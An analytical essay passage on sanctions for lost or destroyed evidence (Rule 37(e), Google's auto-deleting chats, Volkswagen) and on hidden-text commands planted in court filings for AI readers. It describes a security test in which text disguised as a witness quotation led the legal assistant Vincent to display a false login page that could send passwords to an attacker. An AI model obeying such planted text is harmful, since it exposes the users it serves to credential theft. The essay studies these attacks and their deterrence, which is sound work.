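Courts have dealt with missing records for much longer. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the information is lost and can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before presuming that the lost information was unfavourable, letting the jury presume so, or deciding the whole case against the party.

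The theory of adverse inference has no such condition. In Dye's model, the buyer marks down every supplier without logs. American judges accept a less accurate inference in order to protect parties that lost records through carelessness. This is a defensible choice, especially when the penalty is losing the case, but it also protects a party that destroys its records and leaves no sign of why. Even a duty to keep records can't remove that protection, because carelessness alone doesn't justify an adverse inference.

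Two lawsuits against Google show how much the punishment for failing to preserve evidence depends on the judge. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and the company left that choice to them even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In a case brought by the games company Epic, the judge found that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. He told the jury that it could assume the lost messages were unfavourable to Google, and in December 2023 the jury found against the company. In the US government's case over internet search, another judge criticised the same practice in August 2024 but imposed no sanction, because he had already found Google liable on other evidence and thought a sanction would not change the result.

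The second judge's reasoning makes sense if the only aim is to decide the case correctly, but it weakens deterrence. A party that expects to lose anyway has little to fear from an inference that it would have lost. It might as well delete the messages and hope the surviving evidence is too weak.

Deleting evidence can also be a separate crime. Volkswagen's guilty plea included obstruction of justice because employees had destroyed thousands of documents as investigators got closer. Prosecutors could prove this partly because many people took part and some of them talked.

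### What the record leaves out

All these cases involve attackers who got caught, and most of the hidden-text attempts failed. The court's software stopped the command in Parauapebas, and there was no AI system to receive the one in Connecticut. The 11 decided cases that lawyers reported to Brazil's Superior Court of Justice are more worrying, but it isn't known whether an AI system read those commands or whether they changed a result.

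A security test has shown that hidden text can work on legal software. According to Lee and Wood, in December 2025 security researchers at PromptArmor planted text disguised as a witness quotation in a document and gave it to Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. When a user asked for quotations from the document, Vincent displayed a false login page that could send the user's password to an attacker. The researchers reported the flaw, which a criminal would have had no reason to do, and the maker fixed it.

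Nobody knows how many people have tried such attacks. If the Brazilian search found 80% of the hidden commands in those six million filings, there were about 50 in total, but if it found 10%, there were 400. The number of rulings is growing, but that may be because courts began to search seriously in May 2026 and are finding old attacks that nobody had noticed. A court could get better evidence of the trend by running the same search on filings from before and after the Parauapebas ruling, which received national publicity. A sharp fall would suggest that the sanctions deter people, unless lawyers had only switched to forms of concealment that the search misses. With just 40 confirmed cases, a small change could be due to chance.

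This record includes almost no subtle attacks, and the exceptions left unusually clear proof. X published its restrictions, and Google's deletion setting was company policy. An executive who tells a colleague over lunch to file the calibration reports where they will be hard to find leaves no such proof.

American procedure has a rule against overwhelming an opponent with disorganized documents. A party must produce documents either as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business or sorted by the request they answer. A judge who finds a breach will usually order the party to sort the documents, which costs the party little more than complying at the start would have. A supplier whose archive is always chaotic can satisfy the rule by copying the archive as it stands. If the supplier made the archive chaotic on purpose years before the dispute, the opponent will struggle to prove it, and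 any record of the episode will show only an ordinary argument about document production.
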